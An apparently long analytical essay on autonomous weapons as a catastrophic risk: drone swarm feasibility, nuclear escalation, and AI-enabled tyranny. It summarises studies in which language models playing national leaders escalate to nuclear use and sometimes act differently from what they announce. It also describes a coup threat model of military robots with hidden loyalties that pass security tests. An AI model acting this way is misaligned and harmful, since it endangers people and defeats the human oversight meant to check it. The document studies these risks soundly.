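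This contest gives little support to Turchin's view that defences must always lag behind, but it doesn't show that defences will win. Cost could favour the attacker if the drones are small. Powers reports that one type of Ukrainian interceptor costs just under 2,000 dollars. That is far less than the price of a long-range drone worth tens of thousands, but nearly four times the price of a drone worth 500.

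#### How autonomous the drones are

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot still chooses the target. A fibre-optic cable overcomes jamming while keeping the pilot in control. The National Guard's change suggests that autonomy was not yet the best answer to jamming, at least for that force.

Pilots also remain a weak point. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone crews to push them back from the front. The battlefield figures are therefore good evidence about factories, prices and defences, but only indirect evidence about weapons that would need no crews. Reliable autonomy could let an attacker launch far more drones at once, but each drone would still have to be built in a factory and reach its victim.

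#### Soldiers and civilians

Drone warfare on a front line is a poor guide to what drones could do to a city, let alone the whole world. Soldiers have dugouts, nets, jammers, training and guns, and most civilians have none. In its first hours, an attack on an unsuspecting city could therefore kill far more people per drone than an ordinary day of fighting in Ukraine.

On the other hand, soldiers have to enter places where drones are waiting for them. Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep along the front where Ukraine can systematically attack Russian troops. Russian infantry still cross parts of it in groups of two to five, carrying several days' supplies and using special sheets to hide from heat-sensing cameras. Many die, but the survivors gather near Ukrainian positions.

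The front is about 1,200 kilometres long, so the belt covers roughly 36,000 square kilometres. The world's land outside Antarctica is almost 4,000 times as large. Covering all of it as densely as Ukraine covers its front would take nearly 40 billion drones a year, and small groups of careful people would probably still survive. Most people live on a small part of that land, so an attacker could reach them with far fewer drones, but would have to search the rest as well to cause extinction.

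### Range, shelter and warning time

Bogosian, who had defended AI weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised some of the most detailed practical objections to the idea of mass drone attacks in comments on Aguirre's essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. Bogosian wrote that drones at Aguirre's price of 100 dollars had a range of only about 100 metres, while those that could fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Bogosian also argued that drones released from a single container at 20 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to spread over a radius of 10 kilometres, and that explosions and phone alerts would warn people well before then.

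At any moment, most people are inside a building or vehicle, and Bogosian expected the drones to run out of power within minutes. If such attacks became a serious threat, cities could cover pavements and launch defensive drones, and people could wear helmets and spend more time indoors.

Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative because it assumed that attack drones would improve very little and that governments would be willing and able to protect every vulnerable place. Even if the defences worked, he argued, they would cost a great deal of money and make society much more fearful. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attack drones should also imagine better defences.

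Events since 2020 have weakened the point about range. Choussat writes that cable-guided drones can fly up to 40 kilometres, and small attack drones costing hundreds of dollars now routinely fly much further than Bogosian expected. Drones that wait for victims, which Choussat also describes, would remain dangerous for longer than a few minutes.

The point about warning time is much stronger for the whole world than for one city. After an attack on the first few cities, people elsewhere would start to shelter, and their armies would look for the source. To avoid this, an attacker would have to strike almost everywhere at once.

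Shipping the drones would be easier than distributing them undetected. Aguirre estimates one container for every 100,000 deaths, so killing all of humanity would take 82,000 containers, which about seven of the largest container ships could carry. But if each container served a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, covering all the land outside Antarctica would take more than 400,000. Reaching most people would take far fewer, but the attacker would still have to place weapons in thousands of cities, in nearly every country, without any customs officer, spy or truck driver noticing.

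### Production and rival weapons

Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms could soon kill a million people across several regions, partly because the world made so few military drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that armies would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine now makes more than 2,000 small attack drones every three hours. The forecast may have counted only larger, more expensive models, but even the consumer market, which sold about 5 million drones in 2020, was smaller than Ukraine's current annual output.

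Maas and colleagues accepted that such attacks could become feasible if all commercial supply chains switched to making autonomous weapons. They also warned that governments might raise production quickly if they came to see swarms as decisive in a war between major powers. Something similar has happened with piloted drones, so limited production is now a much weaker reason to doubt that swarms could kill a million people, though it is still a very strong reason to doubt that they could kill billions.

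Their other main reason, which has held up better, is that states that want to kill on an enormous scale already have cheaper ways to do it. Maas and colleagues cite a price of 4.9 million dollars for an American B61 nuclear bomb. A bomber that carries 20 of them adds 42 million, or about 2 million per bomb. At 200,000 deaths per bomb, as in Aguirre's San Francisco example, each death would cost about 35 dollars, less than a tenth of his estimate for drones. This leaves out the cost of developing nuclear weapons, but most governments rich enough to build a gigantic swarm have already paid it or rely on an ally that has.

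A 1969 United Nations study put the relative cost of causing civilian casualties over a given area at 2,000 dollars with conventional weapons, 800 with nuclear ones, 600 with chemical ones and 1 with biological ones. These figures are badly out of date, as Maas and colleagues acknowledge. Governments also consider more than cost when choosing weapons, and a swarm might spare buildings or be easier to obtain than nuclear material. But those advantages matter to someone who wants to conquer a country or threaten a neighbour, and would be of little use to someone trying to kill everyone.

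If each drone were armed to kill dozens of people, fewer drones would be needed, but Maas and colleagues point out that the supply of munitions would then be the limit. The drones would also have to be larger, which would make them more expensive and easier to shoot down.

### What could carry the harm further

All of these calculations count victims one by one because the weapons kill them that way. Bullets and explosives, unlike soot from a nuclear war, do not harm people in distant countries. For swarms to threaten humanity without hunting down billions of people, some mechanism would have to spread the harm, and there are several candidates.

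#### Collapse of food and power supplies

Attacks on infrastructure could harm many more people than the drones hit directly. Maas and colleagues list internet connection points, narrow shipping canals, major farming regions and nuclear power plants as targets where damage could cause disruption worldwide. They doubt that such attacks would kill a million people. They may underestimate the deaths from a long and widespread disruption, because many countries depend on imported food and fertiliser.

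Drones don't block sunlight as soot does, so farmers could plant again the next season. Engineers could repair power lines unless new attacks stopped them. To kill on a global scale, the attacker would have to keep hitting infrastructure in many countries for months or years, without the victims making peace or destroying its factories.

Leftover drones might prolong the damage. Turchin compares them to landmines, which keep killing civilians for decades after a war, except that drones could move. A field full of them would be dangerous to farm. But small machines with moving parts wear out in rain and cold, and Turchin notes that drones are more fragile than smartphones. The danger would probably fade much faster than it does with mines.

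Swarms could most plausibly contribute to a global catastrophe by causing infrastructure to collapse, but missiles, bombs, cyberattacks and piloted drones could damage the same targets. Autonomous weapons might make a sustained campaign cheaper or easier to extend, but nobody has estimated by how much.

#### Biological and other agents

Drones could also deliver a biological, chemical or radioactive weapon. A contagious disease could spread around the world from person to person, so an attacker would not need billions of drones to deliver it, and might not need any. If the weapon were not contagious, the drones would still have to reach the victims directly.

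Maas and colleagues consider the use of autonomous weapons to deliver biological agents poorly studied, and think the danger depends mainly on the agent. Autonomous delivery might make a biological attack somewhat easier, which would make drones a risk factor for a pandemic. That is a reason to worry about both technologies, but the pathogen would cause the spread, not the drones.

#### Factories that build more factories

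One commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that, in the medium term, autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe mainly by starting a nuclear war, unless they could replicate themselves. Drones could multiply somewhat like a virus if automated factories made both weapons and more factories.

Ukraine's current output would have to double about 13 times to produce enough drones to kill everyone if one in ten succeeded. This would take 13 years if output doubled every year, but little more than a year if it doubled every month. Self-expanding factories could also escape the limits of a military budget, because human labour would no longer account for most of the cost of their products.

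No existing factory comes close to copying itself. Turchin describes only partial self-replication, in which a large robot factory helps to build the next one. Full self-replication would also need mines, chip plants, battery makers, power stations and a transport network that ran without people. Such a complex would be huge, conspicuous and easy to bomb while it was still growing. Rival countries could also use the same technology to make interceptors. These defences might fail against a group with a long lead in automated industry, but that lead would then be the main danger, and drones would be only one of the industry's products.

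#### Extreme miniaturisation

Smaller drones could be cheaper to make and easier to carry. Aguirre writes that ten million gnat-sized drones could fit in a suitcase. Turchin cites a much more extreme proposal for a suitcase of 50 billion poison-carrying machines, each weighing 200 micrograms. Those figures can't all be right, because the machines would weigh ten tonnes in total.

Even ten tonnes would be easy to ship, so the more serious doubts are about what such tiny machines could do. Maas and colleagues think drones this small are unlikely to be useful for much beyond reconnaissance, because they have so little room for power, computing and weapons. The smallest flying robot Turchin describes weighs 0.08 grams, and in 2018 it could not carry a useful battery or computer. Very small insects can fly, navigate and find people, so such a weapon is physically possible. But Aguirre's gnats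 would fly at about 1 kilometre an hour, and a light wind would blow them off course.

Smaller drones would be cheaper and easier to deliver, perhaps enough to meet two of Turchin's conditions. But the harm would not spread by itself, because each drone would still have to find its own victim. Turchin suggests that living insects altered to be deadly could outperform drones because they reproduce. Such insects would be a biological weapon and would raise the same questions about control and ecology as any other.

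#### A combined catastrophe

Turchin thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. He imagines a third world war in which nuclear weapons destroy cities and bunkers, diseases reach remote populations, and drones attack people the other weapons missed. He thinks humanity could survive if drones alone killed nine-tenths of the population, but further losses from disease or radioactive contamination might prevent the survivors from recovering.

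In that war, soot and disease would cause most of the harm to people far from the fighting. Drones could make it harder to shelter, farm or rebuild, and might kill some people who would otherwise have survived. Whether they would prevent recovery and make the collapse permanent depends on how few people were left and how long the drones kept working, and no one has modelled either.

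## The case that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely

Autonomous weapons could endanger people worldwide just by making a nuclear war more likely or harder to stop. Maas and colleagues rate this danger well above that of drone swarms alone. They describe six ways in which military AI could lead to nuclear escalation, from computers that order a launch to cyberattacks on command systems. Most of the six involve no autonomous weapons, so they don't show that such weapons in particular make nuclear war more likely.

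The mechanisms that people discuss most depend on autonomous weapons to different degrees.

| Mechanism | How it could lead to nuclear war | Does it need autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for war | Leaders use force more readily because fewer of their own soldiers would die | Partly, since piloted drones have a similar effect |
| Fighting at machine speed | Weapons react to one another before commanders can step in | Yes, though cyberweapons could do something similar |
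| Threats to second-strike forces | A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons launches them early or builds more | Partly, since satellites, missiles and piloted drones can also threaten them |
| AI in warning and command | Leaders act on a false alarm or bad advice | No |

### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

A government may be more willing to use force if none of its own soldiers can die. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre gives the example of the United States, which has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries. He expects autonomous weapons to let more governments make such strikes. He also thinks they would make attacks harder to trace and assassinations easier, with unpredictable political results. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argues that the expense and deaths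 of war have sometimes pushed governments towards diplomacy, and that cheap weapons could weaken that pressure.

This argument applies better to war in general than to nuclear war. Most of the countries where the United States has used drones had no nuclear weapons, and Pakistan, which did, tacitly accepted many of the strikes. Nuclear powers avoid fighting one another largely because they fear nuclear retaliation, and robots do not reduce that fear. Even so, a drone attack can look like a fairly safe way to hit a nuclear-armed neighbour. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones against each other during four days of fighting, which also included missile strikes on air bases. That conflict followed a massacre of tourists in Kashmir and was not started by drones, and it ended in a ceasefire.

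On the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, described another possible route to war. Governments can count a rival's tanks and aircraft, but they can't easily tell whose swarming software is better, so both sides may think they would win. People also tend to trust automation too much, as several fatal accidents with early versions of Tesla's Autopilot showed. Scharre could see arguments both ways, since AI could also help governments notice an army preparing to attack, which would make surprise attacks harder.

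### Flash war

Scharre also warns of a "flash war", in which weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. The idea comes from financial markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast, and after the crash they cancelled some of the most abnormal trades. Wars have no comparable mechanism for stopping the fighting, and the deaths they cause can't be reversed.

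A flash war might begin with two rival navies sending autonomous vessels and aircraft into the same waters, programmed to fire if attacked. Nobody has tested the two sides' software together, because both keep it secret. One drone mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back within seconds, and others nearby join in. By the time commanders understand what is happening, both navies have lost equipment and perhaps a crewed ship, and neither knows whether the other meant to attack.

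Some small-scale evidence supports the first step. Warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing their crews. A similar mistake involving a nuclear-armed rival's aircraft could start a crisis.

Aguirre doubts that better technology would solve the problem, because commanders want weapons whose behavior they can predict, but an enemy can exploit predictable behavior. When autonomous weapons fight one another, each side therefore has a reason to make its own less predictable. Each side also wants to react faster than the other. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed and thinks it could push a military to take humans out of decisions it would rather leave to them.

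But a flash war could not turn nuclear by itself while people still controlled the nuclear weapons. Scharre pointed out that missiles and armies take time to move, however quickly software reacts. An exchange of missiles might last several hours, and even a very fast invasion would take days. So leaders would probably have some time between the first clash and a nuclear launch, though they might be frightened, angry and badly informed. Scharre also thought it might take 30 or 40 years before militaries fight this way on a large scale, except in cyberspace. Drone warfare has changed so quickly since 2022 that it could easily happen sooner.

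The most relevant experiment is a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues had people play out a future conflict in East Asia between countries with many autonomous systems. They found that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the ..." (quoted in Jones).

The wargame is better evidence than a thought experiment, because people had to respond to what the machines did. But the conflict was conventional, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen or how often it would lead to nuclear war. The organisers also had to decide how future weapons would behave, with little experience to guide them. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames and suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians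 by mistake.

### Threats to second-strike forces

A second-strike force can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. If two rivals both have one, neither can expect to gain from attacking first. Countries protect these forces by hiding submarines at sea and moving missiles around on lorries, and AI could make both easier to find. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that image-recognition software had great potential for tracking mobile missile launchers. Maas and colleagues suggest that cheap autonomous naval drones could follow submarines.

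Destroying an entire nuclear force would still be extremely difficult, and Scharre called a successful disarming strike "super unlikely". Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all (0.95¹⁰⁰), and on average five survive. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. The attacker would also have to destroy the submarines and shoot down any missiles the survivors launched.

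A government that thinks it could lose its missiles to a first strike, even if it is wrong, has a reason to launch them early in a crisis and to build more in calmer times. Scharre thinks American advances in drones, satellites and other systems are partly why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Drones that stay near another country's nuclear forces could also look like preparation for an attack, even if they are only there to watch.

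Much of this danger would exist without autonomous weapons. A drone that only follows a submarine and reports its position is not a weapon, and satellites already do a lot of the tracking on land.

#### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used cheap drones to attack part of Russia's strategic air force. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on lorries, hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins, and released them close to several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of those. Pilots flew the drones through mobile phone networks, with software to help if the connection failed, so the attack was mainly piloted rather than autonomous.

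Russia's published doctrine says it may use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Russia did not use them after this attack. It responded with large missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian cities, much like those it was already carrying out.

The attack therefore shows that a country can lose nuclear-capable aircraft to drones without starting a nuclear war. But this case was unusually safe. Russia relies much more on its submarines and land-based missiles for retaliation, and Ukraine did not attack those. Russia had also been using the bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine's motive was obvious. And Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. An unexplained drone attack on Russian submarine bases during a crisis with the United States would be much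 more alarming.

A single attack that did not lead to nuclear war is also weak evidence about small probabilities. If an attack like this had a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still be a 95% chance that it did not.

### False alarms and bad advice

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight glinting off clouds for missile launches. Scharre doubts that an AI system would reliably make the same judgement. Nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack, so engineers can't properly train such a system or test whether it works.

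The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s. A computer system called VRYAN estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Intelligence officers had an incentive to keep sending reports, whether or not they had learned anything, so the system ran on bad data. Scharre thinks it would be better to use AI to argue that an alarm is false and suggest what to check.

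AI could affect a nuclear decision without being connected to the launch system. Maas and colleagues mention AI-generated disinformation, pressure to decide faster, and hacking by a third party that wants to provoke a war between two others. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even software for recognising objects or planning missions can amplify errors elsewhere in the information that reaches leaders.

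Some of this is official policy. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes his testimony in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, and wants the American military to use language models to help it understand how a conflict might escalate.

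### Language models in simulated crises

To study how language models would handle a nuclear crisis, researchers have had them play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models. Eight simulated countries went through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

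In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

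Models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much less common. It happened three times, and only once because a model chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into all-out war. When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of its games without one. The headline figure of 95% therefore depends partly on the scenarios Payne chose, and it comes from only 21 games.

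In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) at first got a very different result. The researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the AI models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so it isn't clear which difference between the studies affected the results.

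The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Eight models advised real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, with many variations, and answered every question five times. They recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Their advice was also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same question agreeing only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

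Jensen and colleagues asked separate multiple-choice questions, so their test, unlike Payne's, can't show how a crisis might build up over many turns. They also had no human answers for comparison. In an earlier simulation of a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

Even the language of the question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, gave nine models the same history of a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

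Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these games are evidence about language models, but not much evidence about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. This explanation is plausible, but League and Dawson's results suggest that the goals in the game may matter more.

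The simulations give good reasons not to rely on a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis, since the advice can change with the deadline or the language, or when the model is asked again. They don't show how often leaders would follow bad advice. They also didn't test whether autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, so campaigners who cite them against "killer robots" are using evidence about a different technology.

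### Promises of human control

Automatic retaliation is an old idea. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which commanders could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with only a few people involved.

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

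These statements leave most of the details open. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that countries have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. A wider agreement looks difficult. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the parties to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons failed to reach consensus at their 2026 review conference.

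It would also be hard to check whether a country was keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government would show them how its command software works. Scharre still thinks the promises are worthwhile. A government that considers automatic launch unwise has good reason to avoid it whatever its rivals do.

A person with the final say could still have little real control if they saw only an AI system's conclusion and had five minutes to decide. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, at a minimum, leaders must know which assessments come from AI, be able to question them, and have the time and authority to disregard them.

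### Soldiers saved and lives put at risk

One of the main arguments for autonomous weapons is that they could save soldiers' lives. Aguirre accepts that this is a real benefit, but argues that even a tiny increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh it. His calculation compares the two:

net lives lost = (rise in the probability of nuclear war × deaths in a nuclear war) − soldiers saved

The break-even rise in the probability of nuclear war is the number of soldiers autonomous weapons would save divided by the number of people the war would kill. If the weapons saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, that rise is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points. Any larger rise would kill more people on average than the weapons would save.

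That is a very small rise. If an accidental clash had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war, and that war had a 1 in 200 chance of turning nuclear (both figures are invented), one clash would be enough to cause that rise.

Bogosian, the critic of Aguirre's essay, thought autonomous weapons might save many more people. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over 30 years.

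| Lives saved | Deaths in a nuclear war | Break-even rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 1 billion | 0.065 percentage points |
| 650,000 | 4 billion | 0.016 percentage points |

At the low end of Aguirre's ranges for the chance and death toll of a nuclear war, raising the chance by one-tenth adds 500,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 650,000 lives saved. But Bogosian considered a 10% chance and four billion deaths closer to the average of those ranges, and with those figures the same rise adds 40 million expected deaths. Bogosian conceded that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects, but thought a rise of one-tenth was too pessimistic.

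It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives. Scharre gives the example of Richard Gatling, who hoped his rapid-firing gun would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers an army needed, but the gun made war much deadlier. In Ukraine, drones have spared many soldiers dangerous jobs but also cause most of the casualties.

#### Could robots calm a crisis?

Bogosian's strongest objection was that Aguirre might have the direction of the effect wrong. If the first losses in a clash are machines, leaders may feel less pressure to retaliate. There is some evidence for this from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been much harder if Iran had shot down a pilot.

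Aguirre replied that the same lack of risk makes governments more willing to use such weapons. Iran, too, may have been more willing to shoot because nobody was on board. Both effects could be real, and the overall risk would then depend on their relative size. If clashes became three times as common but each was half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would rise by half. If they became only one and a half times as common, it would fall by a quarter. Nobody has good estimates of how much more common clashes would become or how much less likely each would be to lead to war.

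Bogosian also asked how autonomous weapons could seem safe to their users and still make escalation more dangerous. This could happen if leaders misjudge the risk, or if many governments often take a small risk, which can add up to a large one.

Finally, Bogosian pointed out that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology. Aguirre agreed, and thought this was a reason for caution. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so the poor record doesn't show whether the danger from autonomous weapons is large or small. If they lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save another 50,000 lives by Aguirre's own formula. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary so widely that no one could detect such a small increase or decrease.

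### The weapon or the arsenal?

If a clash between drones led to a nuclear war, it would be strange to say that drones had killed the billions of people who starved. Without nuclear weapons, a flash war between autonomous weapons might still be terrible, but it would not cause the soot and famine that make nuclear war a threat to humanity. Most of today's nuclear danger would remain even if there were no autonomous weapons, which played no part in the Cuban missile crisis or Petrov's false alarm.

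Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, combines the two technologies. It has to steer itself because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. But if people choose its target before launch, it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, and its power to destroy a city comes from its warhead.

Nobody has measured how much autonomous weapons affect the risk of nuclear war, but they might still add seriously to it. If they raised the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least a tenth of humanity from the superforecasters' estimate of 4% to 4.4%, that would add more than three million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of effort at prevention. The effect on human survival would be much smaller, since a one-tenth rise in Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war would add 1 in 10,000.

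Reducing nuclear arsenals, or making them less vulnerable and slower to launch, would help against every trigger for nuclear war, including human error and piloted drones, while restricting autonomous weapons would help against only some. Many campaigners care most about banning autonomous weapons that target people, and Scharre thinks such a ban might be achievable because those weapons have less military value. But it would still allow autonomous weapons that attack ships, aircraft, missile launchers and one another, which are the ones most likely to start a crisis between nuclear powers.

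## The case that robot forces could make a tyranny permanent

A permanent worldwide tyranny could ruin humanity's prospects even if it killed far fewer people than a nuclear war. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers and police, who sometimes disobey. Autonomous weapons that always obeyed would remove that check.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a repressive worldwide totalitarian regime among existential risks, and Ord calls such an outcome an unrecoverable dystopia. It fits their definitions because if neither the people living under the regime nor their descendants can change it, humanity loses most of what it might have become, much as it would by dying out.

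Some researchers reject this way of counting. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to combining the study of extinction with a theory about what humanity's future should be. People can easily agree on whether humanity is extinct, but they disagree about which futures would waste its potential. The researchers who wrote the definitions also don't represent humanity as a whole.

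Permanence is also much harder to show for a tyranny than for extinction, because a permanent tyranny would have to survive everything that ended earlier ones. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years, and few people in 1985 expected the Soviet Union to be gone by 1992.

### When soldiers refuse

Some regimes have fallen quickly because soldiers refused to obey orders. On 11 March 1917, troops in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning soldiers from one of the regiments involved refused to go out again and persuaded others to join them. By evening tens of thousands had changed sides, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

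In August 1991 Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin and other opponents held out in the Russian parliament building, which the plotters planned to storm. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part and several army commanders held back. The coup collapsed within a day.

A general's refusal to obey orders did not stop the Chinese Communist Party from suppressing the 1989 protests in Beijing, and the party still rules China. Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took over his troops, and the government brought in units from several other regions. On the night of 3 June, the troops shot their way into the city, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

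In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the same side as other soldiers, so they act on what they expect the others to do. His explanation fits these cases, and it implies that a mutiny in the streets of the capital can spread within hours, while one general's refusal may change nothing.

Governments know this, and many keep well-paid guard units or use troops with no ties to the local people. The check is therefore unreliable even without robots. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 with human soldiers.

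### What obedient machines would change

Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how coups work without AI, which is a good way to see what AI might change. Today's plotters need many accomplices, any of whom might talk, and then need the rest of the army to go along. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

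- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person.
- The head of an AI project builds military robots with a hidden loyalty, which pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them.
- A few officials have sole access to the most capable AI and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

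This argument is more about taking power than keeping it, and a coup isn't in itself an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He writes that autocracies are limited because they need people to carry out orders, and people often refuse to be inhumane beyond some point. Millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any other military and to suppress dissent by following every citizen around. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run such an army without anyone else's cooperation.

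Michael Aird, a researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Aguirre's essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. Aguirre was unsure whether autonomous weapons would make repressive states more or less stable. Aird replied that if they did make autocracies more stable, or "decouple their stability from how much popular support they have", this could be one of their most troubling effects.

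Aird thought that lasting global totalitarianism might be about as likely as some of the existential catastrophes people usually worry about. The only estimates he knew of came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who in 2008 put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% per century, five times Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. But Caplan was guessing, and he did not really take autonomous weapons into account. Aird added that the argument might be an even better reason to work on surveillance, genetic engineering or global governance than on autonomous weapons.

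#### Finding the opponents

Following every citizen with a drone would be extremely expensive. If a small drone flies for half an hour and takes an hour to recharge, following one person continuously takes three drones. For China's 1.4 billion people that is 4.2 billion drones, or about 2.1 trillion dollars at the current price of a small attack drone. But if a regime used surveillance to pick out the one person in a thousand most likely to organise resistance, it would need only 4.2 million drones, at a cost of about 2 billion dollars.

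Surveillance used to need many people too. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, which is about one staff member or informer for every 60 people. Amodei expects powerful AI to read and understand all the world's electronic communications, and to list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

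The Stasi knew a lot about the protesters in Leipzig, but when about 70,000 of them marched on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot, and the regime fell within months. A state that can find its opponents still needs someone willing to act against them, so surveillance and obedient machines would be more dangerous together than separately.

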